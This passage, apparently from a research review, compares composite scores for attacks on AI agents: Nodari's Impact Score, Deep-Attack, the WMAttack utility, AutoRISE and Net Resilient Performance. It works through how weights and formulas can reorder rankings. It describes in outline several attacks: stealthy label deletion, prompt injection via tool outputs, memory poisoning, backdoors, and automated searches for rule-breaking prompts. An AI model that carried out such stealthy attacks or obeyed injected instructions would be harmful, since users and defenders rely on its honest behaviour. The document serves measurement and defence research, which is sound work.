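| Edge-blinding, every occurrence | 63.93% | 100.00% | 0.4389 |
| Edge-blinding, first run only | 0.19% | 66.40% | 0.8118 |
| Edge-blinding, triggered run, 30% | 0.13% | 66.40% | 0.8127 |
| State-blinding, every occurrence | 95.69% | 100.00% | 0.3432 |
| State-blinding, first run only | 0.28% | 66.40% | 0.8103 |

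The sparing attack's score of 0.8127 is the highest in the thesis. Compared with hiding every occurrence, this attack causes a third fewer failures but tampers with only about one in 770 labels instead of nearly two thirds of them. The squared scores are 66% for the sparing attack and 19% for hiding every occurrence, so by this measure the sparing attack is more than three times as likely to cause a failure unnoticed.

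All eight combinations of the triggered and first-run rules across the two variants have a failure rate of exactly 66.40%, or 664 of 1,000 episodes. Eight tests with independent random events would be very unlikely to match exactly. Perhaps the same starting arrangements led to failure each time, in which case the eight results amount to one finding.

The 30% triggered rule had an average tampering rate of 0.13%. The average would be the same if the attacker deleted one label in each of the 664 failed episodes and none in the others, which would mean that every deletion led to a failure.

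But a rule with a 30% chance of starting an attack should leave many episodes untouched. It did so with the shaped agents, which failed in 4.34% of episodes when the attacker hid the first run and in 1.46% under the 30% rule. The ordinary agent failed equally often under both. The opportunity to attack may have kept recurring until the attacker took it, but Nodari doesn't explain why the rates matched. He warns that results from one agent have low statistical significance and treats them as a promising lead for further work.

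The shaped agents in Keys World also give the opposite ranking. Hiding every occurrence scored 0.2785, with 57.29% failures and 85.91% tampering. Hiding the first run scored lower, at 0.2050, despite a tampering rate of only 0.82%, because failures were so rare.

In Symbol World, edge-blinding made the ordinary agents fail in at most 11.57% of episodes. Nodari points out that each change of state concerns only one of the nine possible instructions, so blocking one change can ruin only about one episode in nine.

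The Impact Score doesn't include reward, so it rated this attack slightly higher than hallucination noise at 50%, even though the noise reduced the agents' reward more. The attack altered 73.17% of labels and scored 0.1380. The noise involved less tampering and scored 0.1335, with a failure rate of 7.13%. The agents lost about 0.14 points per episode under the noise, compared with 0.12 under the attack, because the noise caused wrong symbols rather than timeouts.

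### Which attacks scored highest

The attack with the highest score differs between groups of agents:

| Agents | Highest-scoring attack | Tampering rate | Failure rate | Impact Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World, ordinary | Edge-blinding, every occurrence | 73.44% | 100.00% | 0.4051 |
| Cookie World, shaped | Hallucination noise | 30% | 36.66% | 0.3784 |
| Keys World, ordinary (one agent) | Edge-blinding, triggered run, 30% | 0.13% | 66.40% | 0.8127 |
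| Keys World, shaped | Hallucination noise | 40% | 64.64% | 0.4467 |
| Symbol World, ordinary | Event-blinding, first run only | 53.69% | 39.52% | 0.3031 |
| Symbol World, shaped | Event-blinding, every occurrence | 98.26% | 47.35% | 0.2321 |

Random noise had a higher Impact Score than every targeted attack in two of the six groups: shaped agents in Cookie World and shaped agents in Keys World. Nodari intended the noise results as a minimum standard that any more sophisticated attack should meet.

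The scores are especially odd in Cookie World, where edge-blinding stopped the shaped agents in every episode but scored 0.3497 because the attacker altered 93.00% of the labels. Noise that stopped them in little more than a third of episodes scored higher, at 0.3784. Whether noise should rank higher depends on how well the defender monitors the labels, which the experiments didn't test.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the targeted attacks because they can only delete labels, while hallucination noise also inserts false ones, so blinding noise is a fairer standard. In Cookie World, edge-blinding easily beat blinding noise, which scored no more than 0.1723 against the shaped agents. In Keys World, blinding noise at 50% scored 0.3987 against the shaped agents, while the best targeted attack, an event-blinding attack, scored 0.3586. The noise scored higher even though it made the agents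 fail in 63.57% of episodes, compared with 95.24% for the targeted attack.

### Later use of the score

A search found no later uses of the Impact Score, even in papers that Nodari co-wrote. In 2023, Nodari and Cerutti reported the same hallucination-noise experiments for Cookie World and Symbol World, but gave success rates and step counts without the score.

In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) developed a method for agents to learn their own reward machine from unreliable labels. They measured performance by undiscounted return and left open for future work whether the method withstands the attacks in Nodari's thesis. The expanded 2026 journal version by Parać and colleagues tests the method in more environments and again measures performance by undiscounted return.

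This is only weak evidence against the score. In both papers, the wrong labels come from faulty sensors at preset noise levels. Neither paper involves an attacker who needs to stay hidden, so a penalty for detectability would serve no purpose.

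## What other single scores have been proposed?

Li and colleagues combined harm and restraint in one number before Nodari did. They published their score in May 2022 together with Deep-Attack, an attacker that learns when to interfere. Their score adds its components instead of multiplying them as the Impact Score does. This difference matters most for attacks that do little or no harm.

### The Deep-Attack score

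The victims play Atari games. A standard method calculates how to perturb the image, so the attacker only has to learn the timing. The score is the average of two terms:

- short-term term = share of alterations that change the victim's action − tampering rate
- long-term term = (highest possible return − actual return) / (highest possible return − lowest possible return)

The weight on each term is adjustable, and Li and colleagues set both to one half.

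The share in the short-term term covers only the attacked steps, while the action flip rate covers every decision point. An attacker who interferes once in a game and changes the agent's action that time therefore gets a share of 100%.

Li and colleagues illustrate the score with three cases from Pong. They give 21 as the highest possible return but don't state the lowest. A value of −21 reproduces their figures:

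| Case | Tampering rate | Alterations that changed the action | Short-term term | Return | Long-term term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 100% | 0.44 | −9.38 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 15% | 100% | 0.85 | −8.69 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 4% | 98% | 0.94 | −11.44 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

In Case 1, for example, the short-term component is 1 − 0.56, or 0.44, and the long-term component is (21 + 9.38) / 42, or about 0.72. Their average is 0.58.

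Li and colleagues use the first two cases to show why the return alone is not enough. The damage is nearly the same, but one attacker altered 56% of observations and the other 15%. The point is fair, but the cases barely test the choice of weights. Case 3 has the lowest return and the least tampering, so any sensible score would put it first. Cases 1 and 2 differ by only 0.69 points of return, so Case 2 ranks above Case 1 whenever the short-term part of the score gets more than about 4% of the total weight.

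With equal weights, altering one more percentage point of observations counts against an attack as much as letting the agent recover 1% of the possible range of returns, which is 0.42 points in Pong. At that rate, the extra tampering in Case 1 counts as much as about 17 points in a game where neither player can score more than 21. Li and colleagues' only stated reason for the weights is to balance the two terms.

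### Credit for doing nothing useful

Suppose an attacker alters 1% of observations and changes the victim's action every time, but the victim loses no reward. The short-term component is 0.99, and if the long-term component is 0, the score is 0.495.

In Pong the harmless attack would score slightly higher, at 0.53. Li and colleagues' victim averaged 17.91 without any attack, not the maximum of 21, so the long-term term is already 0.07. Case 1, in which the return fell from about 18 to about −9, scores only 0.58.

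If an attacker never interferes, the share of successful alterations is 0/0. If that counts as 0, the score in Pong is 0.04. Changing one action in a way that does not harm the victim would then raise the score to about 0.53.

An attacker that changes a few actions to no effect scores roughly 0.5, which makes some published results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues trained attackers on one game and used them on another. Attackers trained on Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man often scored around 0.5 on the new games, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that some of the skill carries over.

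An attacker might score 0.48 on Ms. Pac-Man by doing nothing. The attackers trained on Seaquest and on Fishing Derby both got that score when moved to Ms. Pac-Man, and both scored 0.04 on Pong, which matches no interference at all. The ordinary return on Ms. Pac-Man was about 805. If the highest possible return in the formula is far above that, the long-term term is close to 1 without any attack, and half of it is close to 0.5. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't give the range for Ms. Pac-Man, but the matching scores are suspicious.

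### The same formula as teacher and judge

Deep-Attack learns by maximising this score, and Li and colleagues then use the score to compare it with two rivals that never trained on it. One rival spreads its interference uniformly over the game. The other is Lin and colleagues' 2017 method, which attacks when the victim strongly prefers one action. These are the scores when all three use projected gradient descent, which perturbs the image in several small steps:

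| Timing | Pong | Seaquest | Boxing | Ms. Pac-Man | Fishing Derby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Deep-Attack | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Li and colleagues tried two other perturbation methods, for 15 comparisons in total. Deep-Attack scores highest in 12, ties for highest in two, and scores lower in one (0.85 against 0.86 on Pong).

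These results are good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that Deep-Attack is the more harmful attack, because a higher total could come from less tampering, a larger share of changed actions, or more lost reward. The 0.98 on Pong is an exception because neither term can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.95. The attacker must have altered no more than about 5% of observations and driven the return down to about −19 or lower.

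The attacker may also have trained on a slightly different score from the published one. Li and colleagues' formulas truncate each ratio to one decimal place, so a tampering rate of 9% would count as 0. If their training code does the same, the attacker is not penalized for altering less than a tenth of the observations. The scores for the Pong cases are not truncated this way.

### The WMAttack utility

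The score that Guo and colleagues use to guide their search for attacks on world-model agents also adds its ingredients:

Utility = reward drop + 0.25 × action flip rate − 0.15 × log(1 + run time) − 0.05 × variability

Run time is how long it takes to evaluate one attack configuration. Variability is the standard deviation of the return over repeated attacked episodes, divided by the same scale used for the reward drop.

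The main experiments cover 26 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks. The victims are agents trained with DreamerV3, a widely used world-model method. For each new task, WMAttack starts from configurations that worked on tasks where the victim's internal states looked similar. A small language model then proposes changes based on the results. Guo and colleagues compare WMAttack with random sampling and with a search adapted from Claudini, an earlier system. In Claudini, a language model also revises attacks using feedback, but it has no record of other tasks.

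| Tasks | Search | Reward drop | Action flip rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Random | 0.446 | 0.377 | −0.163 |
| Atari | Claudini-style | 0.497 | 0.400 | −0.132 |
| Atari | WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.660 | 0.430 |
| Control | Random | 0.352 | 0.721 | −0.123 |
| Control | Claudini-style | 0.319 | 0.705 | −0.137 |
| Control | WMAttack | 0.682 | 0.800 | 0.174 |

WMAttack produced the largest reward drop on 24 of the 26 Atari games and 18 of the 20 control tasks, so its advantage doesn't depend on a few tasks, although one extreme result on Private Eye pulls the Atari average up. The Atari figures come from the best of six language models that Guo and colleagues tried, but even the weakest gave a reward drop of 0.715 and a utility of 0.114, well ahead of both competing methods.

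The utility has no term for stealth, and a real attacker who had already chosen a configuration would care much less about evaluation time.

The flip rate can add up to 0.25 to an attack's utility even if the attack doesn't harm the victim, although the deduction for run time usually outweighs this. On Freeway, where no attack reduced the victim's reward, the four types of attack had utilities between −0.899 and −0.621. The search still selected a best attack, but only flip rate and run time could distinguish them.

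### What the run-time term measures

Guo and colleagues treat a positive utility as a sign that an attack's strength justifies the effort of finding it. On Atari, only WMAttack's average is positive. However, the sign can depend on the unit of time, which they don't state. With a natural logarithm, a two-minute evaluation lowers the utility by 0.72 if time is measured in seconds and by 0.16 if it is measured in minutes. That difference is more than three times the distance from zero to the lowest rival's average. A faster computer would also raise the utility, by up to 0.10 if it halved the run time.

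The victim's speed matters as well. Guo and colleagues ran WMAttack on ten Atari games against agents built with two other methods, DreamerV2 and IRIS:

| Victim | Reward drop | Action flip rate | Reported time (minutes) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 0.539 | 0.554 | 242.9 | −0.021 |
| IRIS | 0.550 | 0.474 | 830.1 | −0.214 |

The attacks did almost equal damage, but the utility is 0.193 lower for IRIS. The slightly larger reward drop adds 0.011 and the lower flip rate takes away 0.020. Run time accounts for nearly all the rest. IRIS took 3.4 times as long, and 0.15 × log(3.4) is about 0.184. (The reported minutes are too large to be the run times in the formula, but only the ratio matters here, and it is probably similar.)

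Guo and colleagues give the same explanation for the low utility. IRIS looks harder to attack mainly because it is slow to run, so the utility is a poor way to judge which victim is more robust.

Negative scores can also cause problems when a threshold is set as a percentage of the best score. Guo and colleagues measure how often a search reaches 90% of its final best utility. IRIS never does, which they attribute to its negative utilities. If the best utility is −0.20, then 90% of it is −0.18, which is higher than any utility the search found.

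### Net Resilient Performance

Since 2024, researchers have also proposed combined scores for language-model agents, which work on a user's request by calling tools such as a web search or an email program. A common attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. There is usually no return to measure, so researchers record whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. An agent can do both in the same run.

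Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, tested 13 language models against five types of attack and introduced a score called Net Resilient Performance:

Net Resilient Performance = share of tasks completed without an attack × (1 − attack success rate)

A task counts as completed if the agent uses all the tools it requires, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools. These are some of the results:

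| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Net Resilient Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.44% | 100.00% | 43.56% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 54.84% | 66.50% | 30.03% |
| GPT-4o | 64.41% | 79.00% | 28.12% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 20.26% | 1.50% | 1.20% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 19.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The score rates the agent, so higher is better for the defender. More than half of the attacks succeeded against the top-ranked model. The bottom-ranked model, Mixtral-8x7B, had the lowest attack success rate of all 13 but completed none of the tasks. It may have resisted most attacks partly because it was bad at using tools, including the attacker's. This ranking makes sense for the score's intended use, which is choosing a model to build an agent with.

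The score is a poor way to rank attacks because, for any one agent, it gives the same ranking as their success rates. The share of tasks the agent completes without an attack is constant, so the score changes only with the success rate, falling as it rises. GPT-4o, for instance, would score 71.1% against memory poisoning, which succeeded 10% of the time, and 0% against a backdoor attack that always succeeded. The formula also leaves out how much the attacker altered.

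The formula also doesn't penalize attacks that only disrupt the user's task. If an injected message confuses an agent into abandoning the task without using the attacker's tools, the attack success rate is 0% and the agent keeps its full score.

### One name, two formulas

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the name but replaced the first factor with the share of tasks completed under attack. The benchmark covers agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Some of its attacks try to make the agent choose a malicious tool over a legitimate one. Tests without attacks never involve that choice, so they may be a poor guide to how the agent performs under attack.

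This version does account for disruption, including disruption caused by a defence. When Zhang, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a filter that blocks suspicious tool calls, the attack success rate fell from 37.17% to 33.35%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 84.33% to 70.11%. The score dropped from 52.99% to 46.73%, so the agent did worse on this measure with the filter than without it.

The two versions can disagree about which agent is better. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, published the figures needed to calculate both. Here are two of their models, with the scores worked out from those figures:

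| | Llama 3 70B | Command-R+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 34.50% | 25.44% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 18.28% | 25.12% |
| Attack success rate | 20.03% | 0.95% |
| Score using performance without an attack | 27.6% | 25.2% |
| Score using performance under attack | 14.6% | 24.9% |

Llama 3 70B is slightly ahead on the first version and far behind on the second. The second is arguably too harsh, because AgentDojo already counts a task as completed under attack only if there were no adversarial side effects, so multiplying by (1 − attack success rate) penalises the same successful attacks again.

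A more basic problem is that multiplying two averages ignores whether the agent completed the task and resisted the attack in the same runs. Suppose an agent completes the user's task in half of the attacked runs and the attack succeeds in half. If the completed runs are exactly those where the attack failed, the agent both completed the task and resisted the attack in 50% of runs, but if they are exactly those where it succeeded, the agent never did both. The second version of the score is 25% either way. Researchers have a record of every run, so they could instead count the runs in which the agent completed the task and resisted the attack.

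*Learning to Inject* (2026) scores the two outcomes together for each pair of user task and injected task. Its "utility under attack" is 1 if at least one attack attempt carries out the injected action while the agent still completes the user's task. It is also 1 if every attack attempt fails and the agent completes the user's task. This is confusing because the best result for a secretive attacker gets the same value as the best result for the defender.

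### Benchmarks that keep the figures apart

In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures for each model rather than a combined score: tasks completed without an attack, tasks completed under attack, and attack success, each with a 95% confidence interval. They also plot task completion against attack success and mark the models that no other model beats on both. Comparing models this way leaves some pairs unranked, but it doesn't require deciding how to weigh completed tasks against successful attacks.

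Several papers from 2026 also keep the figures separate. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* uses the AgentDojo figures and adds the share of cases in which at least one of several attempts succeeds. *MobileWorldSafety*, a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, gives attack success and task completion side by side. It excludes runs in which the agent never reaches the injected content, so that incompetent agents aren't counted as resistant. Net Resilient Performance deals with the same problem by giving incompetent agents a low score.

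Many papers still don't report both figures. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), only 19 of the papers that use attack success rate also report task performance under the same attack. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on multi-agent systems, recommends reporting performance on ordinary tasks separately from security.

Combined scores remain in use all the same. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, rely on Net Resilient Performance to compare defences. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that make language models break their rules, guided by this score:

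Score = 0.60 × success rate + 0.10 × diversity + 0.10 × novelty + 0.10 × harm categories covered + 0.10 × targets covered

Unlike the last two terms, diversity and novelty don't require successful attacks, so a batch of varied, original prompts that all fail can score about 0.20, as much as the formula gives for a 33% success rate. As with WMAttack, this may be reasonable for a search, where variety helps find something that works later, but it's a poor measure of harm.

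*DREAM* (2025) also uses the name "Impact Score", but for a measure unrelated to Nodari's formula. Its score rates the severity of a breach from 0 to 100, so stealing data scores higher than revealing something harmless.

### Do any of them count altered tool outputs?

For a language-model agent, the natural equivalent of the tampering rate would be the share of tool outputs that the attacker altered. None of the combined scores above includes this share, and none of these benchmarks reports it as a standard result, though two come fairly close.

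Debenedetti and colleagues plot the fraction of tool output that the attacker controls. They use it to explain why attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in tasks involving Slack, where attackers control much of what the agent reads. But this fraction describes the test environment, and they don't use it to adjust the success rates.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, place a program between an agent and its data-analysis tools, much as Nodari's attacker sits between the labelling function and the victim. The program lets a tool run normally and then changes the result, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. They report the share of runs with at least one altered result, which was 74% to 86% for three agents using a GPT model. Task success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points across all runs, including those where nothing was altered. For the agent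 with the largest drop, this implies a drop of about 53 points among affected runs, assuming that the unaffected runs went as they would have without an attack.

In a further experiment, Tao and Yin altered each eligible result with a probability between 25% and 100%. This probability resembles the noise levels in Nodari's thesis, but it applies only to eligible results. A run log would be enough to convert it into a true tampering rate.

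The effect of an attack depends on which outputs the attacker alters as well as how many. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo in which the attacker poisoned the descriptions of four of the most important and most frequently used tools. Attack success rose significantly, and the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks. Net Resilient Performance would reflect the worse outcome but not the attacker's greater access.

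### Adding versus multiplying

In a sum, each ingredient earns points on its own. This is why Deep-Attack's score rewards stealth even when there is no damage to conceal. In a product, stealth only counts in proportion to the damage. The Pong cases show the difference if the short-term and long-term terms are multiplied instead of averaged:

| Attack on Pong | Average of the two terms | Product of the two terms |
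|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Case 2 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Case 3 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 1% tampering, no reward lost | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The order stays the same, but the harmless attack now scores far below Case 1. It would score 0 if the long-term component started from the victim's ordinary return instead of 21.

Multiplying has its own drawbacks. If one factor is zero, the whole score is zero, so Net Resilient Performance is the same for two agents that complete no tasks, even if one obeys every attacker and the other obeys none. Guo and colleagues' reward drop is also negative when an attack accidentally helps the victim, and multiplying it by a factor for stealth would give a stealthy attack of this kind a lower score than a conspicuous one. Adding the two terms would avoid this problem.

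Multiplying two average rates also doesn't generally give the average of the individual products. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report an average Net Resilient Performance of 15.64%, which they calculate by multiplying the average task completion by one minus the average attack success rate. The mean of the 13 individual scores is only 12.48%, because attacks tended to succeed more often against the models that completed more tasks. The two calculations also differ in Zhang, Li and colleagues' test of the filter, where the published average rises by 1.18 percentage points but the mean of the ten individual scores rises by 1.81. With a weighted sum, both calculations would give the same answer.

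For an automated search, a sum may work better than a product. An attacker at the start of training has probably not reduced the victim's reward yet, so under a product its score would be 0 whatever it tried, and it would have little to learn from. With a sum, its score rises when it changes actions, which is a step towards doing damage. This is a problem only when researchers also use the training score to measure harm.

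| Score | What it rates | Inputs | Adds or multiplies | Free weights | Value for a harmless attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Score (Nodari) | Attack | Failure rate, tampering rate | Multiplies | One constant, set at 0.5 | 0 |
| Deep-Attack score (Li and colleagues) | Attack | Share of alterations that change the action, tampering rate, return | Adds | One, set at 0.5 | About 0.5 if it changes a few actions |
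| WMAttack utility (Guo and colleagues) | Attack configuration | Reward drop, action flip rate, run time, variability | Adds | Three: 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 | At most 0.25, usually negative; −0.621 for the best on Freeway |
| AutoRISE score | Batch of attacks | Success rate, diversity, novelty, categories and targets covered | Adds | Five, which sum to 1 | Up to about 0.20 |
| Net Resilient Performance, 2024 version | Agent | Tasks completed without an attack, attack success rate | Multiplies | None | The agent's ordinary completion rate |
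| Net Resilient Performance, 2025 version | Agent | Tasks completed under attack, attack success rate | Multiplies | None | The agent's completion rate under attack |

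## Why can a combined score reverse the order given by the raw rates?

The attack with the highest Impact Score in Nodari's thesis made a Keys World agent fail in 66.40% of episodes. Another attack made the same agent fail in every episode but scored about half as high. That ordering is reasonable only if the second attack's extra tampering matters enough. For some pairs of attacks, though, the same attack should rank higher however much tampering matters.

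### Dominance

One attack dominates another if it causes at least as many failures with no more tampering, and either causes more failures or uses less tampering. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) gives the same definition for any number of measures. It also describes monotone scores, which never fall when a measure improves. A monotone score can't rank an attack above one that dominates it.

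For every positive α, the Impact Score never falls when either the tampering rate or the failure rate rises, but attacks with different rates can tie. In Cookie World, for example, two attacks that never caused a failure both score 0, even though one altered 2.68% of labels and the other 0.84%.

In Cookie World, the attack that deletes every "button pressed" label (73.44% tampering, 100% failures) dominates all five event-blinding attacks on the same agents. The closest of them, hiding the first run, has 73.58% tampering and 70% failures. An attacker who knows the state of the victim's reward machine therefore has no reason to use event-blinding here, whatever weights the score uses.

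An attacker without that knowledge still has to choose among the five attacks. In five of the ten possible pairs, one attack dominates the other. Hiding the first run dominates all three triggered rules, and the 50% triggered rule dominates the 30% and 40% ones. In each of the other five pairs, one attack causes more failures and the other tampers less.

### Where two attacks tie

Suppose attack A causes more failures and attack B tampers less. Write *f* for the failure rate and *t* for the tampering rate. Under the Impact Score, the two attacks tie when

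√*f*ᴀ / (*t*ᴀ + α) = √*f*ʙ / (*t*ʙ + α)

because the α in front of each score cancels. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in α gives the tie point:

α = (*t*ᴀ√*f*ʙ − *t*ʙ√*f*ᴀ) / (√*f*ᴀ − √*f*ʙ)

Below this value B scores higher, and above it A does.

When the tie point is negative, A wins at every allowed value of α even though it tampers more. This happens when A's tampering rate is higher by a smaller factor than the square root of its failure rate is.

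Hiding every occurrence ranks above the 30% triggered rule at any α. It involves 1.181 times as much tampering, but the square root of its failure rate is higher by a slightly larger factor, 1.185. The 40% triggered rule also ranks above the 30% one at any α. The order depends on α in only three of the ten pairs.

When α is very large, tampering hardly affects the score, and attacks are ranked almost entirely by failure rate. When α is very small, the ranking approaches one by √*f* / *t*, which strongly favours attacks that alter almost nothing.

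A competition for AI agents had a similar problem. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares the organisers' ranking of 11 teams with rankings under other settings of the scoring formula. The average agreement was 0.61 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. If there are no ties, about a fifth of all pairs of teams changed order on average. The most influential setting was a multiplier on one term. That term barely affected the score when the multiplier was small and dominated it when the multiplier was large.

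### Three pairs from the thesis

The tie points for three pairs of attacks in Nodari's results differ widely. For each tie point, the last column gives the tampering rate at which a defender would have a 50% chance of noticing the attack, if the squared score is the chance of an undetected failure. That rate is about 0.41 × α, or 21% at Nodari's α of 0.5.

| More failures (tampering, failures) | Less tampering (tampering, failures) | Tie at α | Even odds of detection at |
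|---|---|---|---|
| Keys World edge-blinding, every occurrence (63.93%, 100%) | Keys World edge-blinding, triggered run, 30% (0.13%, 66.40%) | 2.81 | Over 100% tampering |
| Cookie World event-blinding, every occurrence (88.87%, 80.00%) | Cookie World event-blinding, first run only (73.58%, 70.00%) | 1.48 | 61% tampering |
| Cookie World event-blinding, every occurrence (88.87%, 80.00%) | Cookie World event-blinding, triggered run, 50% (74.91%, 65.40%) | 0.57 | 23.5% tampering |

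The Keys World order is robust to the choice of α. To reverse it, α would have to be so large that even an attacker who altered every label would escape notice more than half the time. (The result still comes from a single agent, and no choice of α can fix that.)

In Cookie World, hiding the first run also keeps its lead over hiding every occurrence unless α nearly triples. But the 50% triggered rule would fall behind after only a small move in the even-odds point, from about 21% to 23.5%, and the experiments give no reason to believe one of those numbers over the other.

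The rank of the attack that hides every occurrence therefore depends on α. It ranks fourth of the five event-blinding attacks when α is below 0.21, third up to 0.57, second up to 1.48 and first above that. The other four always stay in the same order.

### The noise level that scores highest

The effect of α is clearer with random noise, because more noise always caused more failures in Cookie World. These are the Impact Scores for hallucination noise against the ordinary agents, recalculated for four values of α. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

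| Noise level | Failure rate | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.72% | 0.1192 | 0.1249 | 0.1286 | 0.1299 |
| 5% | 7.98% | 0.1883 | 0.2260 | 0.2568 | 0.2690 |
| 10% | 15.76% | **0.1985** | 0.2647 | 0.3308 | 0.3609 |
| 20% | 28.14% | 0.1768 | **0.2652** | 0.3789 | 0.4421 |
| 30% | 38.65% | 0.1554 | 0.2487 | **0.3886** | 0.4782 |
| 40% | 46.87% | 0.1369 | 0.2282 | 0.3803 | 0.4890 |
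| 50% | 54.82% | 0.1234 | 0.2115 | 0.3702 | **0.4936** |

Changing α moves the best-scoring level from 10% to 50%, the highest level tested, even though the agents' behavior stays the same. Each of the seven levels scores best for some α. The 30% level scores best when α is between about 0.38 and 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% chance of detection at anywhere from 16% to 28% tampering. Nodari's finding that the score peaks at 30% therefore holds under modest changes to the detection assumption, but not under large ones.

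The choice of α can also change comparisons between victims. At α = 0.5, the score for shaped agents peaks at 30% noise in Cookie World and at 40% in Keys World, which might suggest that an attacker should prefer different noise levels in the two tasks. But at α = 0.2 both peak at 20%, and at α = 1 both peak at 50%.

The choice of α also affects whether noise scores higher than the targeted attacks. For the ordinary Cookie World agents, deleting every "button pressed" label scores highest of any attack only when α is above 0.41. Below that, some level of hallucination noise scores higher. For the shaped agents, the threshold is 0.67.

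Nodari's value of 0.5 happens to fall between the two, so the thesis ranks a targeted attack first for one group and random noise first for the other. If a 15% tampering rate gave a 50% chance of detection, noise would rank first in both groups, and if it took a 30% rate, the targeted attack would.

### One set of attacks, two formulas

The five event-blinding attacks can also be used to compare the Impact Score with the formula Li and colleagues used for Deep-Attack. In Cookie World the return is always 1 or 0, so the formula's long-term component equals the failure rate. Its short-term component depends on the share of alterations that changed the victim's action, which Nodari didn't record. The scores below assume this share is 100% for all five attacks. Using a different value for all five would shift their scores by the same amount.

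| Timing rule | Rank by failure rate | Impact Score (rank) | Deep-Attack score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every occurrence | 1 | 0.322 (3) | 0.456 (2) |
| First run only | 2 | 0.339 (1) | 0.482 (1) |
| Triggered run, 50% | 3 | 0.324 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
| Triggered run, 40% | 4 | 0.313 (4) | 0.431 (4) |
| Triggered run, 30% | 5 | 0.301 (5) | 0.408 (5) |

Both formulas move hiding the first run ahead of hiding every occurrence, but only one also puts the 50% triggered rule ahead of hiding every occurrence.

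Hiding every occurrence has a tampering rate 13.96 percentage points higher than the 50% triggered rule. With Li and colleagues' equal weights, its failure rate must also be 13.96 points higher, or 79.4%, to match the rule's score. With the Impact Score, its failure rate must be (1.3887 / 1.2491)², or 1.236, times the rule's, which is 80.8%. Its actual failure rate was 80.0%, so it scores higher than the rule with equal weights but lower with the Impact Score.

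I wouldn't read much into so narrow a disagreement, and a reader of the thesis shouldn't either.

With ten agents, one more or one fewer trapped agent would change the failure rate by ten percentage points. The order also depends on the assumption about changed actions. If the 50% triggered rule changed the victim's action just 0.7 percentage points more often, it would move ahead under Li and colleagues' formula too.

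More generally, the formulas differ in how large a drop in failures one extra point of tampering can offset. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indexes that rank countries, explains that this exchange rate is constant in a weighted sum but depends on the values in a geometric (multiplied) index. Li and colleagues' equal weights fix it at one to one. Under the Impact Score, one extra point of tampering offsets a drop of about 0.17 points in failures for an attack with 10% tampering and 5% failures, but 1.15 points for the attack that hides every occurrence in Cookie World.

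Changing the constants can't always make the two formulas agree. No value of α ranks hiding every occurrence last among the five, but Li and colleagues' formula ranks it last when the short-term term has more than about 63% of the weight.

### Reversals in the WMAttack results

The utility that Guo and colleagues use can also reverse the order given by the raw damage. For each of the 26 Atari games, they report the reward drop and utility of the best configuration of each of four attack types. The type with the largest reward drop also has the highest utility in 11 games, but not in 13 others.

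The remaining two games are ties. In Asterix, two types share the largest drop, and one of them also has the highest utility. In Freeway, no attack reduced the reward. Of the 20 simulated control tasks, seven are reversals, 11 are agreements and two are ties.

These are four of the Atari reversals:

| Game | Largest reward drop | Its utility | Reward drop of the attack with the highest utility | Its utility |
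|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up'n Down | 0.890 | 0.084 | 0.709 | 0.196 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.837 | 0.170 | 0.697 | 0.193 |
| Hero | 0.772 | 0.157 | 0.643 | 0.229 |
| Q*bert | 0.971 | 0.402 | 0.966 | 0.505 |

In 11 of the 13 reversals, the most damaging attack is PhysCond-WMA, which Guo and colleagues designed for world models. Its utility is probably lower because it takes longer to run. In Up'n Down, its larger reward drop adds 0.181 to its utility relative to APGD-CE, a general-purpose attack, but its total is 0.112 lower, so the other terms must reduce it by 0.293 relative to APGD-CE. If the two attacks had similar flip rates and variability, PhysCond-WMA would have to take about seven times as long to explain that reduction (assuming a natural logarithm and run times well above one unit).

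The attack with the highest utility usually does only slightly less damage than the most damaging one. Across the 13 games, its reward drop is 0.07 lower on average, with a gap ranging from 0.005 in Q*bert to 0.181 in Up'n Down. Guo and colleagues' average reward drop of 1.034 for Atari comes from the attacks with the highest utility. Choosing the most damaging type for each game would raise it to about 1.07.

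### Why some rankings barely move

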